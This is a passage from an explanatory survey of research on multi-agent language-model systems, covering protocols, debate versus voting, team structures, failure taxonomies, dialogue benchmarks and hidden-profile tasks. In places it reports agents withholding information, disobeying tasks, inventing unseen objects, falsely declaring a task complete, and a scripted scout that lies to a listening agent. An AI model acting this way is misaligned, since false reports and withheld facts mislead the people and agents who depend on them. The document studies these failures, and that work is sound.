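| Medium | Time (seconds) | 30.3 | 36.0 | 34.8 |
| | Tokens | 9,965 | 6,420 | 6,556 |
| Complex | Time (seconds) | 51.8 | 45.1 | 45.9 |
| | Tokens | 34,959 | 11,318 | 16,421 |

The single agent was faster on simple and medium questions. On complex questions, which compared several projects, the team was 13% faster and cost 39% less ($0.079 per question instead of $0.130). The single agent kept every tool's output in its context and reread it at each step, whereas each subagent read only its own part.

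This explanation concerns the number of agents and how they divide the material, so a team that split the work the same way over another protocol should save a similar number of tokens. In addition, the subagents called the data sources directly instead of using MCP. The experiment therefore compares one agent with a team, and its advice on when to use each protocol is really advice on when to use a team.

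Predoaia and colleagues avoided this problem by building the same team twice. One agent wrote a software design, a second checked its syntax, a third checked it against the request, and a fourth sent it back for correction if necessary. The first and third agents used qwen2.5-coder:32b. Each version of the team worked through 30 prompts.

Predoaia and colleagues' A2A version needed 1,898 lines of code, 51% more than the 1,255 in their MCP version. Dobrovolskyi's A2A version was more than twice as long as the MCP one, though some of the extra code served the additional agents. Delegating a task took six steps under A2A and two under MCP, but A2A supplied task tracking, which developers using MCP have to write themselves. Predoaia and colleagues did not compare speed, and they present their findings as observations about one design.

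### Results for versions since replaced

ACP was the fastest protocol in ProtocolBench's queue test, but it had merged into A2A before the benchmark first appeared. The results are still of some use to people who maintain the old ACP installations that are still running.

Du and colleagues used version 0.3.3 of the A2A kit, and Sinha and colleagues also used a 0.3 version, so both tested the message format that A2A 1.0 replaced. Dobrovolskyi's agents published their cards at an address that A2A had already dropped in July 2025, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Both comparisons with MCP came before its July 2026 revision. Varshney's is the only speed test here that covers A2A 1.0 and the revised MCP.

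Similarly, some of ProtocolBench's scores may reflect its adapters more than the protocols they represent. The benchmark's sample requests for ACP go to different web addresses from those in the official version that Varshney tested, and its Agora adapter can fall back on a simplified form that sorts messages by keyword.

### Why these tests do not measure understanding

In Varshney's test, an agent counts as ready once it has confirmed that the other agent offers an "echo", an operation that returns its input unchanged. An agent can return a message unchanged without understanding it. Sinha and colleagues timed the messages but did not score the search results. In ProtocolBench's queue, a question counts as a success when a subagent completes it, regardless of the answer's content. Dobrovolskyi checked the figures in the final reports against the data sources and found no errors, but two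 agents don't need to agree on what a request means to copy a download count correctly.

The controls that make the comparisons fair also hide differences in understanding. Yuan and colleagues point out that developers often leave questions of meaning to prompts and to the code that directs the agents. ProtocolBench keeps both constant. The same model also writes and reads the messages, so sender and receiver are likely to interpret a vague phrase the same way, while agents from two companies might not.

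Predoaia and colleagues found that A2A met one more of their seven requirements than MCP did, because A2A has an "input required" state. They based this on the specification, since their own agents never asked for clarification. Changing the protocol does not test whether a model would notice that it needs clarification.

GAIA comes closest to testing understanding, because the agents have to use what others have found and the judge reads their messages. But Du and colleagues do not report how the agents score without exchanging messages, or how a single agent scores when given all the documents. A low score could therefore mean that the agents misunderstood one another, or that the model could not have answered the questions even with all the documents.

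## Debate, voting and team structure

In multi-agent debate, several language-model agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The same agents can also vote on their first answers without exchanging any messages, and this vote serves as a silent baseline for the debate, a comparison that ProtocolBench lacked.

### How a debate works

This form of debate goes back to *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). In an earlier proposal by Irving and colleagues (2018), also called debate, two agents argue in front of a human judge, who decides between them. In the 2023 method, the agents work towards a shared answer without a judge.

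One of its examples is a school maths problem. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. How many gems are there?

1. **Independent answers.** Each agent solves the problem alone. The first tries out some values and settles on 225. The second works out that there are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, which makes 595 gems.
2. **Exchange.** A program copies each agent's answer, including the reasoning, into the other agent's prompt.
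3. **Revision.** Each agent answers again, using what it has read as advice. The first agent accepts the 140 rubies but miscounts the emeralds and answers 560. After another exchange it also answers 595.
4. **Final vote.** By this point the agents usually agree. If they don't, the most common answer wins.

The 2023 tests used three copies of gpt-3.5-turbo and two rounds of debate. On 100 arithmetic problems, a single agent got 67% right, a vote among three agents 69%, and a debate 82%. On 100 school maths problems, the scores in the same order were 77%, 81% and 85%, and the gap between voting and debate was within the margin of error. Debate also raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 64% to 71%. The MMLU test didn't include a vote for comparison, although multiple-choice answers are easy to count.

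The best argument for debate is that it can produce an answer that none of the models gave at first. In one problem, a computer restarts partway through a download, and the download has to begin again. ChatGPT first answered 120 minutes and Google's Bard answered 100. After reading Bard's attempt, ChatGPT gave the correct answer, 160. A vote could only have chosen between the two wrong answers. On 20 problems of this kind, Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and the two together solved 17.

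The agents also gave in to each other easily. Prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. Some debates ended with every agent confidently agreeing on a wrong answer.

### What a vote does without any messages

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

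10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

So the vote is right 68.3% of the time, although no agent has learned anything from another. With 101 such agents it would be right about 98% of the time.

All of this gain comes from the agents' independence. If five agents always give the same answer, their vote is still right only 60% of the time. Copies of one model are likely to fall in between, because they share many weaknesses. Voting lowers accuracy when agents are wrong more often than they are right. If five independent agents are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right 31.7% of the time.

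This is the baseline for debate, which tends to make agents agree. If all five agents end up with the same answer, voting adds nothing, so the debate would have to raise each agent's accuracy from 60% to 68.3% to match an initial vote.

### How much debate adds to the vote

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested whether debate meets that standard. They gave seven sets of questions to teams of five agents and compared several forms of debate with a vote on the agents' first answers. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

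| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Debate, all to all, 2 rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Debate, all to all, 5 rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Debate through a central agent, 2 rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |
| Vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |

Voting had the best average for both models, and more rounds of debate made the results worse. Voting also took less compute, since five agents write five answers for a vote and fifteen for a two-round debate.

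The averages make debate look somewhat worse than it was. On arithmetic, the Qwen agents scored 99% by voting and 76% after two rounds of all-to-all debate. Across the other six tests, they scored 73.4% with debate and 73.2% with voting. With the Llama agents, voting still scored higher when arithmetic was excluded, at 69.7% against 67.2% for debate. In smaller checks with Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4, voting and the best debates had very similar scores.

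These results conflict with those of 2023, and part of the reason may be how the software extracted the agents' final answers. Using the 2023 extraction method, Qwen2.5-7B scored 67.0% by voting and 75.3% by debate on school maths. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to put the answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%. The 2023 method had marked many correct answers as wrong, and debate may have looked good partly because it gave agents another chance to write an answer the software could extract.

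Formatting errors also cause failures in other multi-agent systems. *MASLab* (2025) examined failed runs of one such system, AgentVerse, with Qwen-2.5-14B. It attributes 57% of the failures on a mathematics test to formatting and the rest to wrong answers.

### Why the expected belief does not rise

Choi and colleagues also built a mathematical model of debate. Each agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent that starts with a count of 6 for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one has a 60% chance of giving the right answer. After each round, the agent adds one count for every answer it sees, including its own.

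If five agents start this way, on average three answer correctly, and the belief in the right answer becomes (6 + 3)/(10 + 5), which is still 60%. If four agents happened to be right in a particular debate, the belief would rise to 67%, and if only two were right, it would fall to 53%. Weighted by how likely they are, the possible rises and falls cancel out exactly.

The same holds for any starting belief. If an agent's counts add up to A, its belief in the right answer is p, and it sees N answers from agents with the same belief, then:

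expected new belief = (A × p + N × p) ÷ (A + N) = p

A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value. In this model, debate changes beliefs but does not tend to move them towards the truth.

The final vote gets slightly worse after one round, falling from 68.3% to 67.5% accuracy in the example. All five agents have added the same answers to their counts, so they are more likely to be wrong together.

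Under the model, a vote also becomes almost certain to be right as the team grows, provided the right answer is the most likely one. This guarantee is weak for small teams. For five agents that are each right 60% of the time, its simplest version shows only that the vote is right at least 9.5% of the time.

### What the argument assumes

The martingale result requires each agent's belief to match the average belief of the agents it listens to. This is true if all the agents start out alike and see every answer. The model also assumes that agents answer in proportion to their beliefs and that every answer counts equally, whatever reasoning comes with it.

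The assumption about reasoning matters most. In the gems problem, the first agent changed its answer because the second agent's calculation was sound, but the model counts a sound calculation and a lucky guess equally. The proof therefore leaves out the main way debate is supposed to help, and only experiments can show whether real agents weigh arguments.

Choi and colleagues describe average accuracy as essentially flat from round to round, which would fit the model. For Qwen2.5-7B, this is roughly true on four of the seven tests. On formal logic, however, accuracy fell from 49.4% in the first round to 40.5% in the fifth. The first exchange seems to have lowered accuracy more than later ones did. Qwen agents averaged 81.4% on arithmetic when working alone, but 54.0% in the first round of debate. On these tests, debate did worse than the model predicts.

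In the medical-question experiment by Li and colleagues, however, full reasoning corrected 80% of the receivers that started out wrong and misled only 58% of those that started out right. If both kinds of case are equally common, the share of receivers with the right answer rises from 50% to 61% on questions where only one agent was initially correct. The martingale model rules out such a shift towards the truth. This is probably the best recent evidence for debate, although it concerns single receivers and does not show that a debating team would beat a vote.

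### Changes that escape the result

Debate can improve on agents' starting beliefs if right answers carry more weight than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues showed this by freezing an agent's answer as soon as it was correct. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic was 68%, compared with 50% in an ordinary debate. The method needs an answer key, so the result only shows how much there is to gain. Where software can check an answer, as with a program that has tests, the check could serve a similar purpose.

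Without an answer key, agents can use the team's majority answer as a guide. In one version, agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority. In another, they adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. With two rounds of all-to-all debate, both versions raised Qwen's average from 73% to 76%, mostly by making the debate behave more like a vote. This was still just below the 76.9% from voting alone.

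Changing who sees whose answers can also break the conditions of the proof. If agents sit in a ring and see only their neighbours' answers, their beliefs drift apart and the equation no longer has to hold. Beliefs can then move in either direction, so debate does not necessarily improve. In a small test with such a ring, accuracy stayed close to what a martingale would give.

Agents that differ are a more promising exception, since a weak agent can learn from a strong one. Choi and colleagues gave copies of Qwen2.5-7B different roles, such as doctor, psychologist and programmer. On medical questions, the team scored 84.2% by debating and 82.4% by voting. On school maths, a similar mix of roles scored at most 89.0% by debating and 93.7% by voting. Roles in a prompt don't give agents new knowledge, so this is a weak test of real differences.

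Other results from 2026 are not encouraging for debate. Given the same allowance of 500 thinking tokens, Tran and Kiela's debating teams scored slightly below single agents. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting question on which an agent with a correct minority view gave it up when the others criticized it. On another question, agents working in sequence passed on a confident forecast without checking whether any real evidence supported it. These are individual cases, but they show how agreement can hide a lack of checking.

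### Five team structures on the same budget

The debate tests mostly use short questions that an agent can answer in one go. Practical tasks often take many steps, which a team can divide among its members. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five ways of organising it:

- **Single agent:** one agent does everything.
- **Independent:** several agents work alone, and a program joins their outputs together.
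- **Centralised:** an orchestrator assigns parts of the task to subagents and checks their results.
- **Decentralised:** all the agents exchange messages in rounds of debate until they reach a consensus.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the subagents, which can also message each other.

For the independent team, the program puts the outputs side by side without comparing them or holding a vote, so a poor result for this structure is not evidence against voting.

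The 2026 revision of the study covers 260 combinations of structure, task and model. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. Every structure used the same prompts and tools, and each system had about 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt.

With an equal token budget, teams have fewer tokens for reasoning per turn. Single agents averaged 7.2 turns, with about 670 tokens per turn. Centralised teams averaged 27.7 turns, with about 170 tokens per turn, and hybrid teams averaged 44.3, with about 110. However, the budget may not have covered all the text the agents produced. Centralised teams succeeded almost as often as single agents overall, yet Kim and colleagues report three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents. Both results can be correct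 only if the token count in the second includes text outside the reasoning budget, such as messages. If so, the teams used more text in total, which makes their losses more striking.

### Where teams won and lost

The table shows the single agent's average score and how much two of the team structures changed it, as a percentage of that score.

| Test | Kind of work | Single agent (%) | Independent team | Centralised team |
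|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9 | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8 | −35% | +0.2% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with many tools | 62.9 | −11% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 52.2 | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4 | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | −70.0% | −50.3% |

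Decentralised teams did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). Averaged over all team structures and tests, using a team lowered performance by 0.3%.

The records of individual runs explain the two extremes. In financial analysis, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and didn't have enough room to cover them in depth.

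To make an object in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, places the materials and crafts the object, in that order. Centralised teams assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup took a single step and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did any necessary work. The teams used their budget on messages about a task that one agent could finish in three turns.

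The large differences on these two tests are convincing because they have a visible cause and the results changed in the same direction for every team structure. The results for software repair and command-line tasks are much less certain. Each combination of model and structure attempted only 20 problems, so its margin of error was typically about ±20 percentage points.

### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent can do more than about 45% of a task. This is reasonable, since a strong agent leaves less for the others to fix, while coordinating them still takes effort.

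The threshold comes from a statistical model of all 260 results, in which the benefit of a larger team is 0.040 − 0.236 × b, where b is the single agent's score in standard deviations from the average. The benefit reaches zero at b = 0.17, or a score of about 45%. But the confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be well above or below 45%.

The table has exceptions at both high and low single-agent scores. On office tasks, decentralised teams improved on a single agent that already scored 62.9%, and on command-line tasks, centralised teams did worse than a single agent that scored only 34.4%.

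Kim and colleagues call this pattern their most robust finding, which seems too strong. The 260 results come from only six tests, so many of them are not really independent. When the analysis allows for this, the single agent's own score still has a clear positive effect, meaning that teams do better on tasks that single agents also do well. The term for the loss from adding agents no longer has a clear effect, and Kim and colleagues list it as a directional pattern.

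Their model is more useful for choosing between structures. It picked the best one for 87% of the combinations held back from its training, compared with 20% for a random choice. However, those combinations came from the same six tests as the training data, and the model was poor at predicting success rates on a kind of task that was not in its training data. For a new task, asking whether the parts can be done separately is probably more informative than using the model.

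### How errors grow

Kim and colleagues report that errors were amplified by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams, 7.8 in decentralised teams, 5.1 in hybrid teams and 4.4 in centralised teams. These figures are estimates, based on the text of each run, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, so they do not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers.

The difference in failure rates was far smaller. On average, single agents failed 53.4% of tasks, centralised teams 53.7% and independent teams 63.0%, or 1.18 times the single-agent rate. In the statistical model, error amplification had no clear effect of its own on performance.

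Two types of error were less common under an orchestrator. Agents working alone left out information they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% under an orchestrator. The rate of contradictions was 12.3% to 18.7% for agents working alone and 9.1% under an orchestrator. However, teams also made mistakes that a single agent cannot make, such as misreading a message or doing conflicting work. The rate of these mistakes was 1.8% for centralised teams, 3.2% for decentralised teams and 12.4% for hybrid teams, whose agents had to follow both the orchestrator and each other.

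Larger teams also talk more. On a curve that Kim and colleagues fitted to their averages, the number of turns roughly triples from three agents to six. They infer that in teams of more than three or four, a fixed budget leaves too little for each agent. Their tests with up to nine agents gave less clear-cut results. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

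*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (November 2026) found that agents building applications used the fewest tokens per agent in teams of about eight. Total token use still rose with every agent added, and using fewer tokens per agent does not mean better work. The two studies measured different things, and neither identifies a team size that suits all tasks.

### What goes wrong inside a team

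A team's score does not show how the team failed. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied the records of seven multi-agent systems, which failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. Human experts read a sample of the records and developed a list of 14 kinds of failure. Their agreement score was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The paper's October 2025 version covers 1,642 records.

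*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists the same frequencies for the individual kinds of failure. They add up to 100% across the three categories.

| Category | Share | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), leaving the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.8%) |
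| Checking the result | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

Some later papers, such as *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), still quote 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3% for the three categories. Those figures come from an earlier version based on just over 200 records.

Many of these failures have little to do with communication, since a single agent can also repeat a step, stop too early or act against its own reasoning. Not asking, ignoring input and withholding information together make up only 9.5% of the total. The repeated steps and failed checks suggest that many teams would gain more from better instructions and a reliable test of the result than from more discussion.

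The low figure for withheld information should be treated with some caution, because a reader can't notice that an agent kept a fact back without knowing that the agent had it and that the others needed it. Both are hard to see in an ordinary record, and in tests designed around hidden facts, groups often fail to pool them. The agents in the systems that Cemri and colleagues studied also shared an orchestrator and a workspace, so much of the information was available to all of them.

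Agents with different owners fail in other ways. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares its own list of failures, made for agents that keep their information private, with the list by Cemri and colleagues. Failing to ask for clarification is a more serious problem in this setting. Some failures are new, such as never discovering that another agent has a needed ability. The travel agent in the A2A example could fail this way because it cannot look inside the hotel's system. Losing a shared conversation history cannot occur when the agents never had one.

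*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies multi-round discussions that end in a wrong answer. Its list of behaviours can help a monitor spot a discussion going wrong early. Because the list draws only on failures, it cannot show how often the same behaviours occur in discussions that end well, where an agent may, for example, be right to ignore another agent.

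Yang, Nourzad and colleagues (2026) point out in *COOP²* that a team can succeed because one member did all the work, or fail even though its members cooperated well for most of the task. Their tests therefore include conditions that software can check during the task, such as two agents lifting an object at the same moment. If the agents' plans seem likely to miss a condition, a program opens a temporary communication channel for the agents involved and tells them which condition is at risk. This raised success rates in two simulated environments, but also increased the number of messages and the time spent on decisions.

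## Conversations between agents that hold different facts

Every agent in the debate tests could read the whole question, so voting was a serious alternative to discussion. But when each agent knows something that the others don't, a vote cannot pool those facts, and an agent has to volunteer them or ask for them. MT-PingEval, a benchmark from February 2026, tests pairs of language models in this situation and varies how often they can take turns.

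### Five games with private information

In each game, two players see different things and work towards the same answer.

- **Chess:** Each player sees one position from the same chess game. They decide which position came earlier.
- **COVR:** Each player sees one image, and they answer a question about both, such as how many of the images show a woman watching a child in a helmet.
- **MD3:** One player describes a photo. The other looks at six photos and picks the match, or answers that there is none.
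- **Tangram:** The players do the same with abstract geometric figures.
- **Name-game:** Each player has a list of nine people, with details such as employer and favourite musician. They look for the one person on both lists.

Software can score all five games without a judge. Each answer has a fixed form, such as "mine", "yours" or a row number, and the program that sets up the game already has the correct answer. This makes it practical to run 1,000 examples of each game.

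The games differ in how much conversation they need, which MT-PingEval describes with levels of interactivity. At level 0, the player who answers needs nothing from the other player. At level 1, the answering player needs only one message from the other. At level 2, the answering player has to send something first, usually a question. For example, to find out whether your picture has more beads than mine, I ask how many beads yours has, and you reply "three".

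The level also depends on how clever the players are. In chess, the number of pieces never goes up and pawns only move forward, so a player can tell the partner almost everything that matters in one short message by reporting the piece counts and the most advanced pawns. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to use this method, and it sometimes miscounted. Other models tended to list a seemingly random selection of pieces.

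### One budget, more or fewer turns

Each player has 128 tokens for the whole game, and the software divides them equally among that player's turns. The two players have 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns between them. With two turns, one player sends a summary of up to 128 tokens and the other answers. With sixteen, each player speaks up to eight times, using at most 16 tokens each time.

The baseline is the two-turn game, in which one message gets through, so the comparison measures what going back and forth adds to a single summary. In principle, extra turns should never hurt, because a pair with sixteen turns could send the same summary in pieces.

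The designers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without "thinking" (private reasoning before a reply), along with GPT-4o and two smaller models, Qwen-VL8B and Gemma3-12B.

| Game | Effect of more turns |
|---|---|
| Chess | Some improvement for the Gemini models without thinking; GPT-4o, Qwen and Gemma stayed near 50%, the level of guessing |
| COVR | Mostly flat; from 2 to 16 turns, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 61.5% to 58.8% with thinking and rose from 53.2% to 59.3% without it |
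| MD3 and Tangram | Every model got worse |
| Name-game | Large improvement |

Conversation therefore clearly beat the single summary in only one of the five games, with smaller gains for some Gemini models in others. Even these gains may have had little to do with the partner. On COVR, Gemini 2.5 Pro benefited from more turns only when it could not think privately, which suggests that it was using the conversation to reason. Thinking tokens did not count towards the budget, so longer games also gave thinking models more chances to reason, but this did not improve their results on COVR.

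The gain in the name-game came mostly from guessing. Players usually proposed one person per turn, so they could soon try all nine. At sixteen turns, a program that proposed a random person each turn beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking.

In one successful game by Gemini 2.5 Flash, Alice and Bob spent six messages asking about individual people, employers and star signs. Alice then happened to mention an Isabella who worked at Tesla, and Bob chose his own Isabella without checking her allergies, the last detail listed. Isabella was the only first name on both lists, so Bob could have answered at once if Alice had opened by listing her nine first names.

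In the photo and tangram games, players instead stopped too soon and answered with less information than they could have had. On MD3, Gemini 2.5 Pro used on average fewer than four of the sixteen turns allowed. At 16 tokens a turn, that is less than 64 of the 256 tokens available to the pair, despite an instruction in the prompt that asking was better than guessing wrong.

In further runs, each message kept the same length limit, so extra turns gave players more text in total. Results on COVR, MD3 and Tangram still did not consistently improve, though the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash got better at chess. When the total budget was fixed, newer Gemini models showed much the same pattern as the older ones.

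### How people compare

In an earlier study, people playing a version of the MD3 photo game found the right photo in 86% to 91% of games, more often than the models did. The comparison is rough because the conditions differed. People had to rule out twelve wrong photos instead of six, but a match always existed, and they could talk as much as they liked within a five-minute session. They also spoke, while the models wrote.

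People needed to say little. A typical turn was five words long, and the two players together used about 60 tokens in a whole game. Models mostly used fewer than 50 tokens each, so their totals were not always larger, but they achieved less with them.

MT-PingEval looked for an explanation in the way models talk, including the possibility that they agree too easily. In eight-turn chess games, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes suggested an answer before committing to it. Of the suggestions its partner accepted, 95.0% were right, compared with 91.4% accuracy across all its games. The partner therefore had some ability to pick out good suggestions, but it still accepted about half of the wrong ones.

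People used far more filler than the models, so filler does not explain the gap. Nearly nine in ten of their conversations contained "okay", "um" or something similar. People also stayed on the subject from one turn to the next better than all but one of the model set-ups. But thinking made the models' conversations less coherent while improving their chess, so coherence can't fully explain the gap. Poor planning seems the most likely remaining cause, and it is consistent with both the name-game and the early guesses.

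### A silent pair and a talking pair

Unlike MT-PingEval, *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) included a condition in which the agents say nothing. Two agents worked in a simulated house, one controlling a four-legged robot and the other a humanoid. Both robots could carry objects, but only the humanoid could clean them, fill them or switch them on. The agents started in different rooms and each knew only what it had seen, so a short message could save a long search.

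The silent pair could not send messages. In costed dialogue, an agent that sent a message gave up its action for that turn. In free dialogue, it could send a message and act in the same turn. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür also tried prompts that encouraged the agents to talk more. The table shows the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Pair | Tasks completed (%) | Parts of tasks completed (%) | Clashes (%) | Messages per task |
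|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 70.6 | 75.5 | 94.1 | 0 |
| Costed dialogue | 52.9 | 71.6 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Costed, encouraged | 47.1 | 61.5 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Free dialogue | 41.2 | 52.0 | 22.4 | 13.4 |
| Free, encouraged | 39.2 | 41.0 | 1.4 | 19.2 |

Two agents clash when they plan at the same moment and choose the same action on the same object. Talking nearly eliminated clashes, but the pairs that talked completed fewer tasks. The silent agents duplicated each other's work almost constantly and still did best, probably because the limit of 10,000 simulator steps was high enough to allow for the wasted work. Claude 3.5 Haiku also did 37 percentage points worse with costed dialogue than in silence, and Mistral Large did 5 points worse.

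Every set-up faced the same tasks. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür chose 100 in advance and dropped 20 that failed to finish in at least one of the dialogue conditions, which, if anything, favours dialogue. It is unclear how many tasks the table covers, because neither 80 nor 100 tasks can produce these completion rates. The rates match 36, 27, 24, 21 and 20 successes out of 51. If the total was 51, the silent pair completed nine more tasks than the pair with costed dialogue.

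The content of the messages explains much of the loss. About two thirds of the objects and places that agents mentioned were things neither of them had seen. Some were guesses about what they would find, and others were inventions. Only 12% of the mentions in costed dialogue, and 8% in free dialogue, were of things that the sender had seen and the partner hadn't. These shares come from a program that searched for exact object names and, in free dialogue, missed most mentions in ordinary prose.

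In one episode, the agents agreed that a task was complete when it was not, and the pair scored zero. Without dialogue, an agent would have had to check for itself. Dialogue could also help. On a task that involved moving a toy pineapple and some toy food to the kitchen shelves, the silent pair completed a third of the parts and the talking pair completed all of them.

All three models are old, and the result does not hold for dialogue in general. In *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue*, agents with a partial view worked faster when they talked. The house experiment still shows that fewer clashes do not prove better cooperation.

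### Judging the conversation itself

An evaluator cannot tell from a task score whether a pair of agents failed because neither asked a question or because one misread the answer. Reading thousands of conversations is slow, so researchers often use another model to grade them. The grades are useful only if people would give similar ones.

King and Flanigan (2026), in *Dialogue-SWEBench*, studied conversations between a coding agent and a simulated user. The user knows the full description of a software problem but starts with a vague request to fix it. The agent can see the code but has to ask for the missing details. The two hold different facts, but the user only answers questions and does not share the work.

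A judge model, Gemma 4 31B, graded each conversation from 1 to 3 for naturalness (how easy the agent was to talk to) and for coherence (whether its turns followed logically and led towards a solution). People graded 360 of these conversations, 30 for each of 12 combinations of model and agent design.

| Quality | Agreement on single conversations (weighted kappa) | Same ranking of two systems |
|---|---|---|
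| Naturalness | 0.70 | 100% of 42 pairs |
| Coherence | 0.51 | 84.3% of 51 pairs |

Weighted kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it counts a two-grade disagreement four times as heavily as a one-grade disagreement. The ranking test covers only pairs of systems that people had clearly told apart. The judge was therefore fairly reliable for comparing systems, but its coherence grade for a single conversation is less reliable.

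King and Flanigan found no clear relation between grades for naturalness and the share of problems solved. The number of messages asking for information was a better indicator of success, since for each model, the agent design that asked most often also solved the most problems. A model classified these messages, and its agreement with people was 0.87, perhaps because spotting a question is easier than grading a whole conversation.

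A model that asks more questions than another does not always do better. On a simple repair, GPT-5 sent the user a long list of questions, many of them unnecessary, and the user answered two. GPT-5 never returned to an important question that the user had skipped, and its solution ignored bad inputs, but the user wanted them to raise an error. The smaller GPT-5-mini asked two useful questions. Across all the problems, with the same agent design, GPT-5-mini solved 58.8% and GPT-5 solved 58.0%.

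When the simulated user stopped replying after the opening request, GPT-5-mini's success rate on a sample of 50 problems fell from 68% to 40%, so the replies mattered. Removing the replies tests a conversation more directly than judging its style does.

### Facts that only one member has

Tasks like those in HiddenBench, where the shared facts favour the wrong option, are called hidden-profile tasks. Stasser and Titus introduced them in the 1980s to study human groups.

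Suppose four agents choose between two houses, and each advantage counts for one point. All four know three advantages of Ash Road (a lower price, a larger garden and a nearby station) and one advantage of Birch Lane (a newer kitchen). Each agent also knows one advantage of Birch Lane that the others don't: a new roof, a dry cellar, a quiet street or a good school.

Each agent counts three points for Ash Road and two for Birch Lane, so all four choose Ash Road if they vote without talking. With all the facts together, Birch Lane wins by five points to three. Adding voters with the same shared facts would not help, because they would make the same mistake. If only one agent shares its facts, the other three count three points for each option. Three agents have to share their facts before a majority prefers Birch Lane.

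Human groups often fail these tasks. Members bring up shared facts more often than private ones and tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, according to *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025). In the house example, the second habit is enough to keep every private fact hidden, because all four agents initially prefer Ash Road.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested groups of four Claude agents on choices of this kind, including hiring, investment and buying property. The agents discussed two options and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option by majority about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although single agents with all the facts scored close to 100%. A coin toss would score 50%. If silent groups would score near zero, as in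 the house example, discussion closed about 85% of the gap between silent groups and fully informed agents for Mythos 5, and roughly a fifth to a third of it for the other models.

Anthropic concludes that performance rises with the intelligence of the model, which may be right, but most of the rise comes from one model. On HiddenBench, Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well its groups did. The 15 models they tested, all older than Mythos 5, averaged 30.1% in groups and 80.7% as single agents with all the facts. On three of the tasks, human groups reached 38.5% after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had every fact from the start.

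More discussion does not reliably help. GPT-4.1 groups on the same three tasks improved up to 15 rounds and then got worse at 20, which may mean that the agents were becoming more convinced of the wrong answer. Telling the agents that others might hold different facts raised accuracy from 23% to 37%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 47%.

A fixed procedure worked much better. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summed up the evidence and any remaining doubts before voting. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 tasks from 4% to 80%, even though the agents were not told that their information differed. In the house example, asking for a reason against Ash Road would prompt each agent to mention its point for Birch Lane.

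### A scout that lies

In Anthropic's other test of how agents handle information, a listener depends on four scouts. The listener makes ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two roads to take, about a world it cannot see. Each scout reports on part of that world, and the parts overlap. One scout lies at a fixed rate about things that affect the decision. Nobody tells the listener that a scout might be unreliable. The scouts follow a script, so the test measures only the listener's judgement.

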